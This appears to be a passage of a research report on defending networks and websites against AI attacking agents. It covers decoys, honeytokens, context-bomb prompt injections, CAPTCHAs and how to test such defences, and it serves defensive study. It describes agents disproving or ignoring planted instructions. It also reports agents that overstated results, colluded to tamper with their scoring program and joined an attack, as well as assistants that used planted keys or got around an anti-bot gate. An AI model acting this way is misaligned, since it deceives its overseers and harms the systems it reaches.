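CAPTCHAs are the gate whose effectiveness depends most directly on what a model can do. Proof of work required only enough skill to write or run a solver, which current models have. Beyond that, its effectiveness depends only on the attacker's computing power. The effectiveness of rate limits depends on how many addresses the attacker has, and that of charges on how much money.

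If the cryptography is sound, a model can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, however well it reasons. It can still look for a mistake in the software that checks the signature, or steal the key. Attacking agents already collect credentials. Keeping the key in a chip that never releases it prevents copying, but an agent that controls the computer may still be able to use the chip to sign.

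In the same forum discussion, one participant objected that networks of hijacked devices would "just borrow your id". Another replied that a site could then block that identity, which would give its owner a reason to clean up the infected device. Blocking works best when the site can recognise the same identity next time. Anonymous tokens make blocking harder, because the site can't tell the issuer whose device to cut off.

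Attackers can pass an identity check with stolen or rented identities, so the protection it gives depends on what those identities cost. Suppose a site allows each identity 100 requests a day, and renting an identity costs $5. An attacker making a million requests in a day needs 10,000 identities, which cost $50,000. A break-in that takes 400 requests needs four identities, which cost $20, or only one if the attacker spreads the work over four days.

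Inside a company's network, an attacker has fewer identities to choose from, because the company issues them. Requiring a key as well as a password makes password guessing useless. If an agent steals an employee's key, it can reach whatever that employee can reach until someone notices and cancels the key.

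## Do these measures hold up as models improve?

Whether a measure holds up depends on why it works. Tricks that exploit a weakness in the model are already failing against newer models. Decoys hold up better when an agent can't distinguish them from the real thing without revealing itself. Measures that only raise the cost of an attack become weaker as models get cheaper. Few researchers have tested the same measure on successive models, though, so much of the evidence comes from single experiments.

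### Three things a measure can rest on

| A measure can rest on | Examples | How it should age |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness of models | Hidden instructions, text that triggers a refusal, CAPTCHAs | Badly, because developers have reasons of their own to remove the weakness |
| A fact the attacker can't check | Honeytokens, unused addresses, consistent decoys | Well, until the attacker finds a safe way to check |
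| A cost | Tarpits, output flooding, proof of work, charges | According to prices and the number of agents, more than how clever they are |

Companies that sell email assistants want them to ignore instructions hidden in emails. When a developer trains a model to do this, defenders also find it harder to use hidden instructions to stop the model during an attack. Developers can't train a model to avoid fake passwords planted as honeytokens in the same way, because a model can't be certain that a password is real without trying it.

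Many measures depend on more than one of these. Tracebit's first context bombs combined text that relied on the model's safety training with an alarm that relied only on the agent not knowing the secret was fake.

### Weaknesses of models

Wang and colleagues, who built AgentSnare, also tested 13 fixed tricks on current models. The tricks included a notice forbidding penetration tests, a false claim that the owner had fixed every known flaw, and an instruction to stop and report that there was nothing to find. Across six models, they affected fewer than 20% of an agent's steps on average.

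Wang and colleagues then planted all 13 tricks at once on the 15 applications from the main AgentSnare experiment, again giving four models three attempts at each. The models compromised the real application in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application, the same number as without the tricks. Each model's count was also unchanged.

The agents' records suggest three reasons:

- Six tricks had nothing to do with what the agent was trying at the time, so it ignored them.
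- Five were cheap to disprove. One advertised a user account with a weak password, but the agent looked at the machine's list of users and found no such account.
- Two competed with stronger evidence from the real application. One used control characters to garble the web server's version number. The agent worked out the correct number and went on with an exploit that it had already confirmed.

Most of these tricks came from *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, whose techniques had worked well against models such as GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues' results don't establish that newer models are more resistant, because they didn't run an older model for comparison. They also adapted the tricks to comments in web pages and other text that an agent sees along the way. This wasn't a full retest of Mantis, which had delivered its hidden text only after an agent exploited a decoy, when agents were easier to steer.

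The blogger technoyoda tried the same simple injections on an older and a newer version of Claude Sonnet. The older version sometimes obeyed them, while the newer one resisted every time. But technoyoda points out that, unlike these simple tests, real tasks have many steps and fill the context window with text from several sources.

The wording of an injection also matters a lot. *A 30-model benchmark on tool-use exfiltration under naturalistic prompt injection* tested whether ordinary agents would send a credential to an attacker. With the same task, tool and credential, 37% of the models sent it when the injection was conspicuous and 73% when it sounded natural. Many models may have learned to recognise typical injections without learning to distrust their source. Defenders could therefore keep using hidden instructions for longer by wording them like ordinary error messages, at least against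 the weaker models.

Some companies that sell decoys share Schneier's objection that attackers can use models without guardrails to get around texts that trigger a refusal. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) calls such triggers "cute" but no long-term solution.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, published in September 2026, tests that case by comparing Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, with "abliterated" versions that no longer refuse requests. Tracebit wrote a new text that stopped both the original and the abliterated versions without relying on a refusal. Removing the refusals also seems to have made the model a worse attacker. Across 82 attacks, the abliterated versions gained administrator access in 2.3% of runs, compared with 20.5% for the original.

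Those percentages are consistent with one success in 43 runs and eight in 39, and all the runs used variants of one model. A larger model, or one whose refusals were removed more cleanly, might lose less of its ability. The new text may also exploit some other weakness that developers will eventually fix.

### Facts an attacker can't check

Suppose an agent finds a password that is real with probability p. A working password is worth V to the attacker, and a fake one that raises an alarm costs L. Trying the password pays off on average if

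p × V > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as p > L / (V + L). If 5 of the 25 passwords on a network are fake and nothing distinguishes them, p is 0.8 for each one. A better model can't improve on that figure by thinking harder. It should still try a password unless an alarm would cost more than four times what a working password is worth.

Usually something does distinguish them, such as a name that doesn't match the company's other accounts. A better model can notice more of these clues and work out a different p for each password. Agents spotted that the AWS environment was fake while Tracebit was developing its test range, even though Tracebit specialises in making such environments convincing.

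An agent may also know in advance what to look for. A description in the prompt raised the share of honeypots that *Rouxii* recognised from 19% to 97%, so agents can get better at recognising honeypots even if models don't improve. Tracebit expects its own published research to enter models' training data soon.

Wang and colleagues ran the same honeypot-hunting agent, using GPT-5.4, against AgentSnare on the same 15 applications. The table compares it with an ordinary attacking agent that also used GPT-5.4.

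| Measure | Ordinary agent | Honeypot-hunting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Applications compromised without a defence | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Applications compromised with AgentSnare | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Tool calls spent on the decoy | 37.7% | 39.6% |
| Claims of success that rested on decoy evidence | 96.5% | 77.6% |

The honeypot hunter was more careful than the ordinary agent about what it submitted as proof, but it spent just as much of its budget on the decoy. It also made 68 other claims, compared with the ordinary agent's 6, and none of the 68 was correct either.

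This is encouraging for defenders, but the test was small. GPT-5.4 compromised only three applications without a defence. If those three successes had been distributed at random across the 30 defended and undefended cases, all three would have been in undefended cases 11% of the time. The two agents also differ in more than the warning, so the warning may not explain the whole drop in fake completions. The descriptions also covered other honeypots, and an attacker who had studied AgentSnare might know which questions it answers badly from its record of facts.

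An attacker that only suspects which machines are honeypots can still use that suspicion to divide a limited budget between machines, as the agents in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* do.

Companies that sell decoys expect them to keep working because decoys seem to offer what the attacker wants. Thinkst argues that an attacker who wants access to a cloud account can't resist a key to one. Tracebit doubts that anyone can easily train a model to attack superbly and never fall for deception, since attacking an unfamiliar network means following promising leads.

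The argument is strongest for alarms, because an agent has to open things to find out what they are. But an attacker can still succeed with a model that takes bait if it reaches its target before anyone responds. In Tracebit's November tests with the modified ARTEX, Astra took a median of 12 minutes 36 seconds to touch its first canary, while the other five models took between about 1.5 and 4 minutes. If stronger models search more selectively, the alarm may come later. The tests don't yet show such a pattern, because the quickest model to touch a canary was GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is also recent.

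### Does suspicion itself slow an agent?

Decoys might also help by making attackers doubt things that are real. The Tularosa study tested this on 130 professional red-teamers, people organisations hire to attack their systems. Its 2×2 design varied whether the network contained decoys and whether participants knew that it might. According to *Rouxii*'s summary, participants who knew deception was possible made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys.

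Tracebit's 951-run benchmark found something similar in agents. According to Brucato (2026, *Webinar*), a warning could "dramatically cut full compromise". Cox points out that defenders can't use this directly because they don't write the attacker's prompt.

Defenders write some of what an attacking agent reads. Tracebit's fake penetration-test report, for example, made several models suspicious of real targets. This worked partly because of a weakness in the models, since the agents that stopped had believed a document they hadn't verified.

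In other experiments, warnings made little difference. The scanners in *WebMaze* still requested mostly decoys after their operators warned them about the maze, and frontier models in the Honeyquest questionnaire often took bait that they had called suspicious. The honeypot-hunting agent compromised as many undefended applications as the ordinary one, so its extra caution didn't visibly make it less effective.

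A vague warning and a precise description of the fakes probably have different effects. An agent that knows only that something may be fake has reason to distrust everything, including the real target. If it knows what the fakes look like, it can skip them and attack the rest with more confidence. This could explain why warnings hurt Tracebit's agents while descriptions helped Rouxii's, but no published study appears to have compared the two kinds of information on the same agents and targets.

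### Costs when models get cheaper

An attacker's profit can be small enough for a trap to wipe it out. In Anthropic's tests on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, GPT-5 produced exploits worth $3,694 and cost $3,476 to run, leaving a profit of $218. If traps had multiplied the running cost by 1.6, the smallest increase Tracebit measured for any model in its combined test, the attacker would have lost about $1,870.

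If token prices then halved, the attacker would make about $910 despite the traps. Models of a given ability usually get cheaper over time, so a defender who relies on making attacks unprofitable has to keep finding ways to increase the attacker's bill. A better model may also need fewer turns to do the same work, which lowers the bill even if token prices stay the same.

Cheaper tokens don't shorten the wait for a slow server, and they don't turn a failed attack into a successful one. They do pay for more attempts, which the harness can run in parallel. With all nine of Tracebit's traps in place, Claude Opus reached an objective in 3 of 10 runs. If each run had an independent 30% chance, the probability that at least one of five would succeed is

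1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Five runs would cost roughly $40 at the average price across models. The true probability is probably lower, because a trap that fools one copy of a model is likely to fool another. Running five copies also gives the defender more chances to notice the attack. If all five use the same stolen account, one alarm may be enough to lock them all out. Running agents in parallel therefore works better against defenses that make attacks more expensive than against honeytokens.

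Defenders can use cheaper and better models too. When a stronger attacking model appears, a defender with access to it could repeat AgentSnare's training with that model as the attacker. This would produce a decoy adapted to the new model's behavior.

The defender may not need an equally strong model. AgentSnare's small decoy writer held off the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 with the help of its record of facts. The attacker has to find a contradiction, and a database helps the defender avoid making one by storing what it has already returned. But Wang and colleagues trained the system once and tested it on the models available at the time. They haven't shown that retraining would keep up with several generations of attackers.

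Tracebit takes the opposite approach, with fixed traps that use none of the defender's tokens while an agent explores them. Cheaper tokens therefore help only the attacker. The traps also don't adapt by themselves, and Tracebit says keeping them effective will take constant testing and revision.

### Which results are trends?

The clearest trend is that attackers are becoming more capable. In Tracebit's tests of 26 models, early releases rarely gained higher privileges, but several newer ones did so routinely. Tracebit also cites an April 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which frontier agents completed a 32-step attack unattended. The institute estimated the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

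As models get better at attacking, even decoys that no model can recognise may become less effective. An agent that quickly finds a real weakness has less need to search, so it may touch fewer decoys and spend less time in traps. The 26-model trend doesn't measure that effect because it covers success at attacking rather than resistance to deception.

There is less evidence of a trend in resistance. Tracebit says more capable models are harder to deceive, but it doesn't give a figure for the change. Successive versions of Claude Opus took less of the bait in the Honeyquest questionnaire, but still took most of it. Newer programs have repeatedly beaten older kinds of CAPTCHA. For hidden instructions, technoyoda's comparison covers only two versions of one model, but it is consistent with the gap between Mantis's 2024 results and the behaviour of newer agents.

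Four of these results each come from a single test: the failure of the 13 fixed tricks, Rouxii's 97%, AgentSnare's result against a warned attacker, and the finding that models became worse attackers without their refusals. The Tularosa study is larger, but its participants were people. These results are all consistent with the idea that weaknesses fade first, but none of them measures how fast they fade.

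To measure whether decoys hold up as models improve, researchers would need to run the same decoys against several generations of a model. They would also need to use the same harness each time, because Astra's results against Tracebit's traps changed a lot when it ran in a different one.

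## What do hostile environments cost legitimate users and defenders?

Decoys are cheap to run. The larger burdens fall on people who struggle with gates, legitimate programs that touch bait, and staff who investigate alarms. A CAPTCHA takes most people a few seconds but can shut out some people with disabilities altogether. Few people see a decoy, but on a busy public site the legitimate clients that touch one can easily outnumber the attackers, so automatic blocking is risky.

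### Time lost to CAPTCHAs

The best-known estimate of the time people spend on CAPTCHAs comes from Cloudflare. In *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs*, Meunier assumed that each of 4.6 billion internet users sees one CAPTCHA every ten days and used Cloudflare's own data to put the time per CAPTCHA at 32 seconds. The total is 14.7 billion seconds, or about 467 years, per day.

*Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) timed users for 13 months on a university website where students create accounts and recover passwords. The 3,625 users, who didn't know they were in a study, took 3.53 seconds on average to solve Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Ticking the box took 1.85 seconds. About a fifth of the users also got a picture puzzle, which took 10.4 seconds.

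The study also estimates that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA. This assumes 100 million puzzles a day throughout, based on a 2010 report of the number of daily users. Nine years of v2 at 3.53 seconds per puzzle account for 322 million hours, and five years of the older distorted-text version at 9.8 seconds account for the other 497 million. The paper's introduction attributes the whole total to v2, although v2 makes up only about 39% of it.

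The v2 figure is about 11 years of people's time per day, or 1/42 of Meunier's estimate, because Meunier assumes 4.6 times as many puzzles and nine times as long for each. Neither estimate is based on a count of the CAPTCHAs people actually solve. The students in the v2 study, who were on a campus network, were also probably faster than most people, and they had to finish because they needed the account. Someone who gives up on a purchase because of a CAPTCHA adds little to either total.

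Checks that run in the background save most of this time. Cloudflare reports that they cut the average wait from 32 seconds to one and let it serve 91% fewer CAPTCHAs. But it also reports serving 7.67 billion checks a day. At one second each, they would still add up to 243 years of waiting a day, although bots would account for a lot of it.

Making puzzles harder for models can also make them slower for people. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) found that people took a median of 3.7 seconds to tick a reCAPTCHA box and generally took longer over games and sliders. The puzzles that Liu and colleagues designed around models' weaknesses took people 31 seconds on average.

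### People whom gates shut out

An average doesn't show who can't pass at all. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft by a working group of the web standards body W3C, describes who has trouble with each kind of gate. The table gives some of its examples.

| Gate | Who may be unable to pass, or struggle |
|---|---|
| Distorted text | Blind or dyslexic people, and people who don't read English |
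| Picture puzzle | Blind people, and people with visual processing disorders |
| Audio puzzle | Deaf people, people with cognitive disabilities, anyone in a noisy room |
| Arithmetic or logic puzzle | People with dyscalculia or other learning disabilities |
| Fingerprint | People without fingers, and older people whose prints no longer register |
| Code sent by phone call | Deaf people |
| Proof of work | People with old devices, who have to wait longer |

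Audio CAPTCHAs are harder for blind visitors than picture CAPTCHAs are for sighted ones. A person can look at a picture for as long as necessary but has to replay a recording, and some services play a new one instead. Some sites using reCAPTCHA v2 refused to provide the audio, telling the visitor that their computer might be sending automated queries.

Measurements of these costs are harder to find than descriptions of them. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) compared reCAPTCHA with a new system of its own. Ordinary users succeeded in 82.5% of their attempts at reCAPTCHA. People with impaired vision succeeded in 70.6% of attempts with their glasses on and 48.4% without them, or about two attempts per success. The 48.4% figure could represent as few as 31 attempts. The test also doesn't show how blind people would do, because people whom glasses help aren't blind.

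Checks that run in the background remove the puzzle, but they judge visitors partly by their browsing data. W3C found that private browsing or blocking cookies could bring the traditional puzzle back for people using assistive software. These visitors have to either give up some privacy or spend time on the puzzle, and those who can't solve it can only give up privacy.

Limiting requests per internet address can also block legitimate users who share one. If a site allows 60 requests a minute from each address, 300 people sharing an office address can each make an average of only one request every five minutes. Mobile networks and privacy services also put many customers behind one address.

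Decoys can also get in the way of legitimate users. Some websites add a form field that sighted visitors can't see, so that they can identify any program that fills it in. Screen readers may still announce the field, so Hilton's loyalty site labelled it as being for robots only and asked people to leave it blank. The label helps people, but a language model can also read it and leave the field blank.

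### Honest programs that take the bait

In the last of his four studies, Ghifiardi put a legitimate agent, which had the correct key for exporting the records, on the same service as a group of attacking agents. In one trial, where the agents ran a 4-billion-parameter model, the legitimate agent opened the debugging page anyway and used the key planted there instead of its own, and the service cut it off. In another trial, with a 9.7-billion-parameter model, the legitimate agent saw the planted key but did not use it. When a fixed script played the legitimate client, it exported the records normally.

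Each result comes from a single trial, so the results show only that this can happen. A larger model might be more likely to stick with the key it was given, but it might also try harder to get around obstacles, as Zakaria's assistant did when it wrote a program to get past Anubis.

If the agent belongs to the defender's own company, the alarm is still useful, because the company would want to know that its assistant uses passwords it happens to find. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, suggests using decoys to detect when a company's approved AI exceeds its boundaries. But if a customer's assistant loses access in the middle of an order, the only result is a lost sale.

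Roh and colleagues tested whether their router would mistake ordinary browsing for an attack. After each run with the defence, a crawler followed links around the site. In 117 runs, the router classified the crawler as normal 115 times, as a suspect twice, and never as a confirmed attacker. Both suspect classifications occurred on one application whose broken links made the crawler request a burst of missing files.

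The crawler never logged in, searched, uploaded a file or used an API, and these actions are more likely to look like an attack. A search for the surname O'Brien, for example, contains an apostrophe, which appears in many SQL injections. A customer whom the router wrongly confirmed as an attacker would be worse off than one it blocked, because the router never moves anyone back and the customer would keep placing orders in a copy of the shop, where nobody reads them. Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way of releasing people.

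None of these experiments included a search engine, an archive, a monitoring service or an authorised security tester. Search engines and archives fetch what a site links to or lists. AgentSnare advertises its fake login partly in the sitemap, which lists pages for search engines to index, so a well-behaved crawler could fetch a decoy file. Such a crawler wouldn't log in to the maintenance account, though, so a login is a much better trigger for an alarm than a visit.

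An owner can exempt its own monitoring service from the defences because it knows which requests to expect. Authorised testers are harder. Exempting them leaves the defences untested, but without an exemption their agents may report planted secrets as genuine, as ARTEX sometimes did, and the owner then pays for false findings.

Hidden instructions meant for attacking agents can also reach legitimate users and their AI assistants. Vero and colleagues told the models running their honeypots to try prompt injection only on visitors that seemed to be AI agents. The models also tried it in replies to ordinary test requests, and the share of those tests they passed fell from 84% to 62%. Tracebit screened its first context bombs on agents doing routine administrative work, so an employee's assistant that read one would probably stop too.

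### Why most alarms can be false

A small share of honest clients can produce most of the alarms, because there are so many more of them. Suppose a million clients use a site and 1 in 10,000 is an attacker. Suppose also that 90% of attackers and 0.1% of honest clients take the bait. Then

100 × 0.9 = 90 alarms are real,

999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 alarms are false, and

90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

of all alarms are real. These figures are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with them.

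| Change to the example | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Every attacker takes the bait | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% of honest clients take it | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 3% of honest clients take it | 90 | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 client in 100 is an attacker | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

Moving the bait to where honest clients have no reason to go helps a great deal, while making it more tempting barely helps. For example, a fake server deep inside a company's network has fewer honest clients nearby than a public website, and few of them have any reason to touch it.

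The crawler check can't show which row applies to a real site. Even if the 117 runs were independent, zero mistakes would be compatible with a true mistake rate of up to about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a defender would need to test about 3,000 independent honest clients without a mistake.

When most visitors are bots, a check stops far more bots than people. *Why we use CAPTCHAs* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that only one of about 300 requests to a site's protected pages passed Cloudflare's check, and it counts the rest as bots. But it also notes a false positive on the login page, and a person who gives up on a check can leave much the same record as a bot that fails it.

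### Responding to an alarm that may be false

If the site in the first example locked out every client that took the bait, about 1,000 of the 1,090 clients locked out would be honest. Having a person review each alarm first would avoid that, but the review may take longer than the 8 minutes of warning that Tracebit's canaries typically gave.

A quick, temporary response is a reasonable compromise. Ghifiardi treats the use of bait as strong evidence, but not proof, and recommends narrow, reversible responses such as his 15-minute lockout. At that length, 1,000 mistaken lockouts would shut out honest clients for 15 minutes each, or 250 hours in total. A person can extend the lockout if the alarm turns out to be real. Suspending one login session is better than blocking an address, which may cut off everyone who shares it.

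A site can also slow down a suspicious client. Rowe, in *Planning Cost-Effective Deceptive Resource Denial in Defense to Cyber-Attacks*, argues that delays buy the defender time and may have little effect on legitimate users. But because delays can look suspicious, Rowe prefers to claim falsely that a file or another resource is unavailable. This false claim is harder on legitimate users, who may believe it and leave.

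Locking out clients only after they touch two decoys would reduce false alarms further. If touching one decoy were independent of touching the other, 81 attackers and only one honest client would touch both. The two probably aren't independent, though, since a crawler that follows links to one decoy will tend to follow links to the other.

### What decoys cost to run

The model fees for planning decoys are small. Roh and colleagues paid a median of $2.02 to $2.40 per application, and the planning took 7 to 16 minutes. In the adaptive version, a model also added decoys during the attack, which cost another $1.76 to $1.92 per run and had little visible benefit. The owner must also host a second, isolated copy of each application, which could easily cost more than the planning.

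Decoys that use a model to write replies cost more to run when more attackers arrive. Wang and colleagues, who built AgentSnare, estimated the cost of holding an agent with different models.

| Model behind the decoy | One session | An hour with 32 sessions at once |
|---|---|---|
| Large commercial models | $0.72–3.61 | $81–485 |
| Small commercial models | Up to $0.31–0.36 | $35–48 |
| AgentSnare's own 4-billion-parameter model | No token fee | No token fee |

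AgentSnare's own model needs a graphics processor, which Wang and colleagues didn't include in the cost, but using that model keeps the bill from growing with each attack. With the most expensive model in the comparison, a full day of 32 sessions would cost over $11,000, so an attacker could use the decoy to drain the defender's budget.

In *Honeyval*, Vero and colleagues found that attacking agents cost on average 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypots. However, some attackers using Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, cost less than the honeypots they attacked. ARTEX users also tend to choose cheap models, so the average may overstate defenders' cost advantage against them.

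The honeypots in *Honeyval* called a model for every request, but an agent could write one program that sent many requests, and an ordinary script would not use a model. The defender could therefore pay for more model calls than the attacker. This risk is lower for a decoy that reuses stored replies or, like AgentSnare, answers from a record when it can.

### Staff attention

Zeltser argues that whether deception catches on this time depends on how much attention defenders can spare. He hasn't seen any major security framework, contract or insurance policy require it, so it competes with compulsory work. He quotes the analyst Josh Zelonis, who said in 2018 that companies saw the technology as "just something else on their network". Another analyst, Augusto Barros, advised buyers in 2019 to check vendors' claims about how many hours of upkeep it needs.

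The example above supports Zeltser's point. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, 1,090 alarms take 182 hours, or more than four weeks of one person's full-time work. That labor costs far more than the $2.40 plan. Decoys also need upkeep even when nobody touches them, because an agent may notice a fake account that no longer matches the real ones.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is more optimistic. Its first guidance on decoys presents them as a cheap way to detect and distract intruders, according to *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026). *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the guidance is also meant for smaller security teams.

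The two views are compatible if a small team starts with a few honeytokens where honest clients never go. These need little upkeep and should produce few false alarms. A fake server that imitates a whole company is a much bigger commitment. Zeltser suggests adding decoys to projects that already have the team's attention, such as managing passwords or dividing up the network.

### When a decoy becomes a way in

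A decoy also gives attackers another piece of software to break into. Vero and colleagues point out that the more realistic traditional honeypots run on real system resources, which exposes their owners to security risks. A honeypot whose replies all come from a language model avoids most of these risks because it has no real command line for an attacker to take over.

Roh and colleagues accept this risk deliberately. In their defence, an attacker can take control of the copy, and only the isolation around it protects everything else. Any real customer data left in the copy could be stolen. The isolation also has to hide from the attacker that it is in a copy. In seven runs, ARTEX could have worked this out from names visible inside the copy, although it doesn't seem to have done so.

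The tools that monitor a decoy can have flaws too. Ghifiardi found and fixed two in the program that collected his system's alerts. One could have let a specially written address reach other machines on the internal network, and the other meant that the program's outgoing connections weren't reliably blocked. Even after the fixes, the program could still look up names on the public internet when it ran on Google Cloud, and blocking those lookups would have needed another rule. A fake password in a file carries much less of this risk because the file runs no software.

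## How can a defender test a hostile environment?

A defender can build an isolated copy of a system, run several attacking agents against it with and without the defence, and count how often each agent breaks in. The comparison matters because an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. A convincing test also needs to include legitimate users and more runs than many published experiments have used.

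### The steps in order

1. State whether the defence should delay, divert, detect or exclude attackers, and pick a measure that fits.
2. Build an isolated replica of the system.
3. Choose the attacking agents.
4. Set limits on time, tool calls and money, and use the same limits for every group.
5. Define success from the target's own records.
6. Run each attacker against each version of the defence, more than once if possible, and start from a clean state each time.
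7. Analyse the results by rules written down before the first run.

| Aim | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Delay | Share of runs in which the attacker has broken in by each minute |
| Divert | Share of runs with real compromise, and share of tool calls that went to decoys |
| Detect | Share of runs in which the alarm came early enough for the defender to respond |
| Exclude | Share of attackers and of honest visitors refused, and what it costs to get past the gate |

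Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how quickly the defender can respond. The median warning in Tracebit's canary benchmark was 8 minutes, so a team that needs 8 minutes to lock an account would be warned too late about half the time.

The replica needs the real system's code and settings, but invented customers and passwords. The defender also needs to check that the test agents are isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 test agents meant to be isolated from one another had shared a message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Before each group of ARTEX runs, Roh and colleagues confirmed that the agent could reach the target but not outside hosts, that it could reach its model only through a proxy, and that the system logged blocked attempts.

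Defenders have to use the target's records to judge whether an attack succeeded, because agents overstate their results and sometimes submit fake evidence that they believe is real. The agent shouldn't be able to alter those records, since the agents that METR investigated worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the program that scored them.

The scoring program itself can also be wrong. In Tracebit's early tests, the scoring code missed some attacks that agents had completed, which would have made any defence look better than it was. Roh and colleagues checked for scoring errors on 20 tasks by giving the real application's scorer an empty answer, the secret from the isolated copy, and the real secret. It accepted only the real secret.

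It also helps to confirm before each run that the defence is switched on. A missing software module silently removed the decoy pages from Roh and colleagues' set-up, and they used only runs made after they fixed it.

### Comparison groups

Each group in the table helps rule out a different explanation for a good result.

| Group | Explanation it helps rule out | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | The attacker would have failed anyway | The agent in *Perry* stole data in only 2 of 10 undefended runs |
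| Ordinary hardening | Fixing the known weakness would have worked as well | Ghifiardi included this group, and hardening alone stopped every theft |
| Plain blocking on the same alarms | Spotting the attacker did all the work, and the deception added nothing | Roh and colleagues had no such group |
| Full defence | (The group under test) | |

The blocking group should keep the same decoys and detection rules as the full defence. The only difference is that a visitor who sets off an alarm gets an error instead of more deception.

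If hardening closes the only weakness, as it did in Ghifiardi's study, the deception has nothing left to prevent. The tester can fix this by leaving a second flaw open in every group, to stand in for weaknesses the owner hasn't found.

### Choosing attackers

Testing with a weak agent can make an ineffective defence look effective. In Tracebit's tests, models without refusals gained administrator access in 2.3% of runs. An agent with that success rate would have a 63% chance of failing 20 runs in a row (0.977²⁰ ≈ 0.63), even if the defence did nothing.

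Ghifiardi guarded against this by deciding in advance that the main study would count only if the agent succeeded in at least 80% of undefended sessions. The rule worked there, but the exploratory trials had no such rule. In one, six agents shared a computer and each completed only about five turns before the three-minute limit. They stole nothing, mainly because they had so few turns and not because of the defence.

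Targets can also be too easy. An agent that finds the flaw at once never encounters the decoys, so a mixture of difficulties is better. Roh and colleagues sorted their 20 new tasks by difficulty before any run. With no defence in place, ARTEX broke into all 6 easy targets, 6 of the 8 medium ones and 3 of the 6 hard ones.

A defender needs to test with more than one model, because the same traps affected different models and harnesses very differently. A reasonable set would include the strongest model the tester can get and a cheap one in a framework that criminals use.

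A defender should tell some of the attacking agents that the system may contain decoys. A warning can change how well an agent attacks real targets, so the defender should also run warned agents against an undefended system. Otherwise, the defender may mistake an effect of the warning for an effect of the defence. Vero and colleagues tested agents on real, vulnerable applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 55% of runs without a warning about honeypots and 69% with one, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 60% to 59%.

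Testing on real applications also shows how well an agent can distinguish them from honeypots. One of the agents, Gemini CLI, recognised many honeypots but mistook real applications for honeypots at a similarly high rate, so its judgement was unreliable.

Test results also go out of date. Tracebit notes that models change so often that having caught a world-class team of human testers three months ago is no longer enough. Defenders should repeat the test at each major model release.

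### Why average times mislead

Suppose a tester measures how many minutes an agent takes to reach its first objective in five runs with traps and five without. These figures are invented.

| Run | Without traps | With traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | Never |
| 4 | 40 | Never |
| 5 | 50 | Never |
| Average of successful runs | 30 | 15 |

The traps stopped three attacks out of five. The attacker still appears twice as fast with the traps because the average time leaves out the runs that never reached an objective, and the traps worked best in those runs.

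The same problem affects comparisons between models. In Tracebit's tests with the modified ARTEX and all nine traps, GPT-5.6 Cyber succeeded in one of ten runs and GLM-5.3 in five of nine. The median time to a first objective, which counts only successful runs, was about 12 minutes for Cyber and 48 minutes for GLM, so Cyber looks four times as fast even though it succeeded less often.

A tester can include the failures by assigning each one the maximum time, as *Perry* does. The average then depends on the time limit the tester chose. With a limit of 60 minutes, the runs with traps average (10 + 20 + 3 × 60) / 5 = 42 minutes. With a limit of 120 minutes, the same runs average 78 minutes.

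It is better to report the share of all runs in which the attacker has succeeded by each minute.

| By minute | Without traps | With traps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 40% | 40% |
| 30 | 60% | 40% |
| 40 | 80% | 40% |
| 50 | 100% | 40% |

The traps made no difference in the first 20 minutes but prevented every success after that. An agent that gives up at minute 12 stays in the count as a failure. If a technical fault ends the run at minute 12, nobody knows whether the agent would have succeeded, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method from medical research, counts the run only up to that point.

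### Other ways to get a wrong answer

Test runs can affect one another. Roh and colleagues used one installation of ARTEX throughout, and it kept a database of its findings. In 147 of 176 runs, the agent's tools returned records from other tasks, and in 22 of those, some records came from an earlier attack on the same flaw. The defence still clearly reduced break-ins when they excluded the tasks affected by those 22 runs, but a fresh installation for each run would have prevented records from carrying over. The target also needs to be reset between runs, because agents in Tracebit's range found footholds that earlier agents had left behind.

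If all the undefended runs come first and a provider updates its model halfway through the test, the two groups may face different attackers. Ghifiardi rotated the order of the groups from one trial to the next.

A test's time limit can make a delay look like prevention. If an undefended attack takes 18 minutes and the limit is 20, a trap that wastes 3 minutes will seem to stop the attack, although a real attacker would carry on. Tracebit's two-hour limit is much safer because agents that face no deception finish long before it.

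The attacker's limits should also be the same with and without the defence. Roh and colleagues gave ARTEX 20 minutes without the defence and 25 minutes with it. The extra time helped the attacker, so it can't explain why break-ins fell. But the difference makes it harder to compare how often exploits worked on the original and on the copy.

A defence will probably do better on the tasks its designers used to tune it than on other tasks. The tester should set some tasks aside at the start and use them only for the final test, as Roh and colleagues did with 20 new tasks.

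### What zero break-ins can prove

If an attacker's true success rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a break-in is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the tester needs 59 runs without a break-in, because an attacker with a 5% success rate would fail all 59 only about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). With 58 runs, the chance is 5.1%, which is slightly too high.

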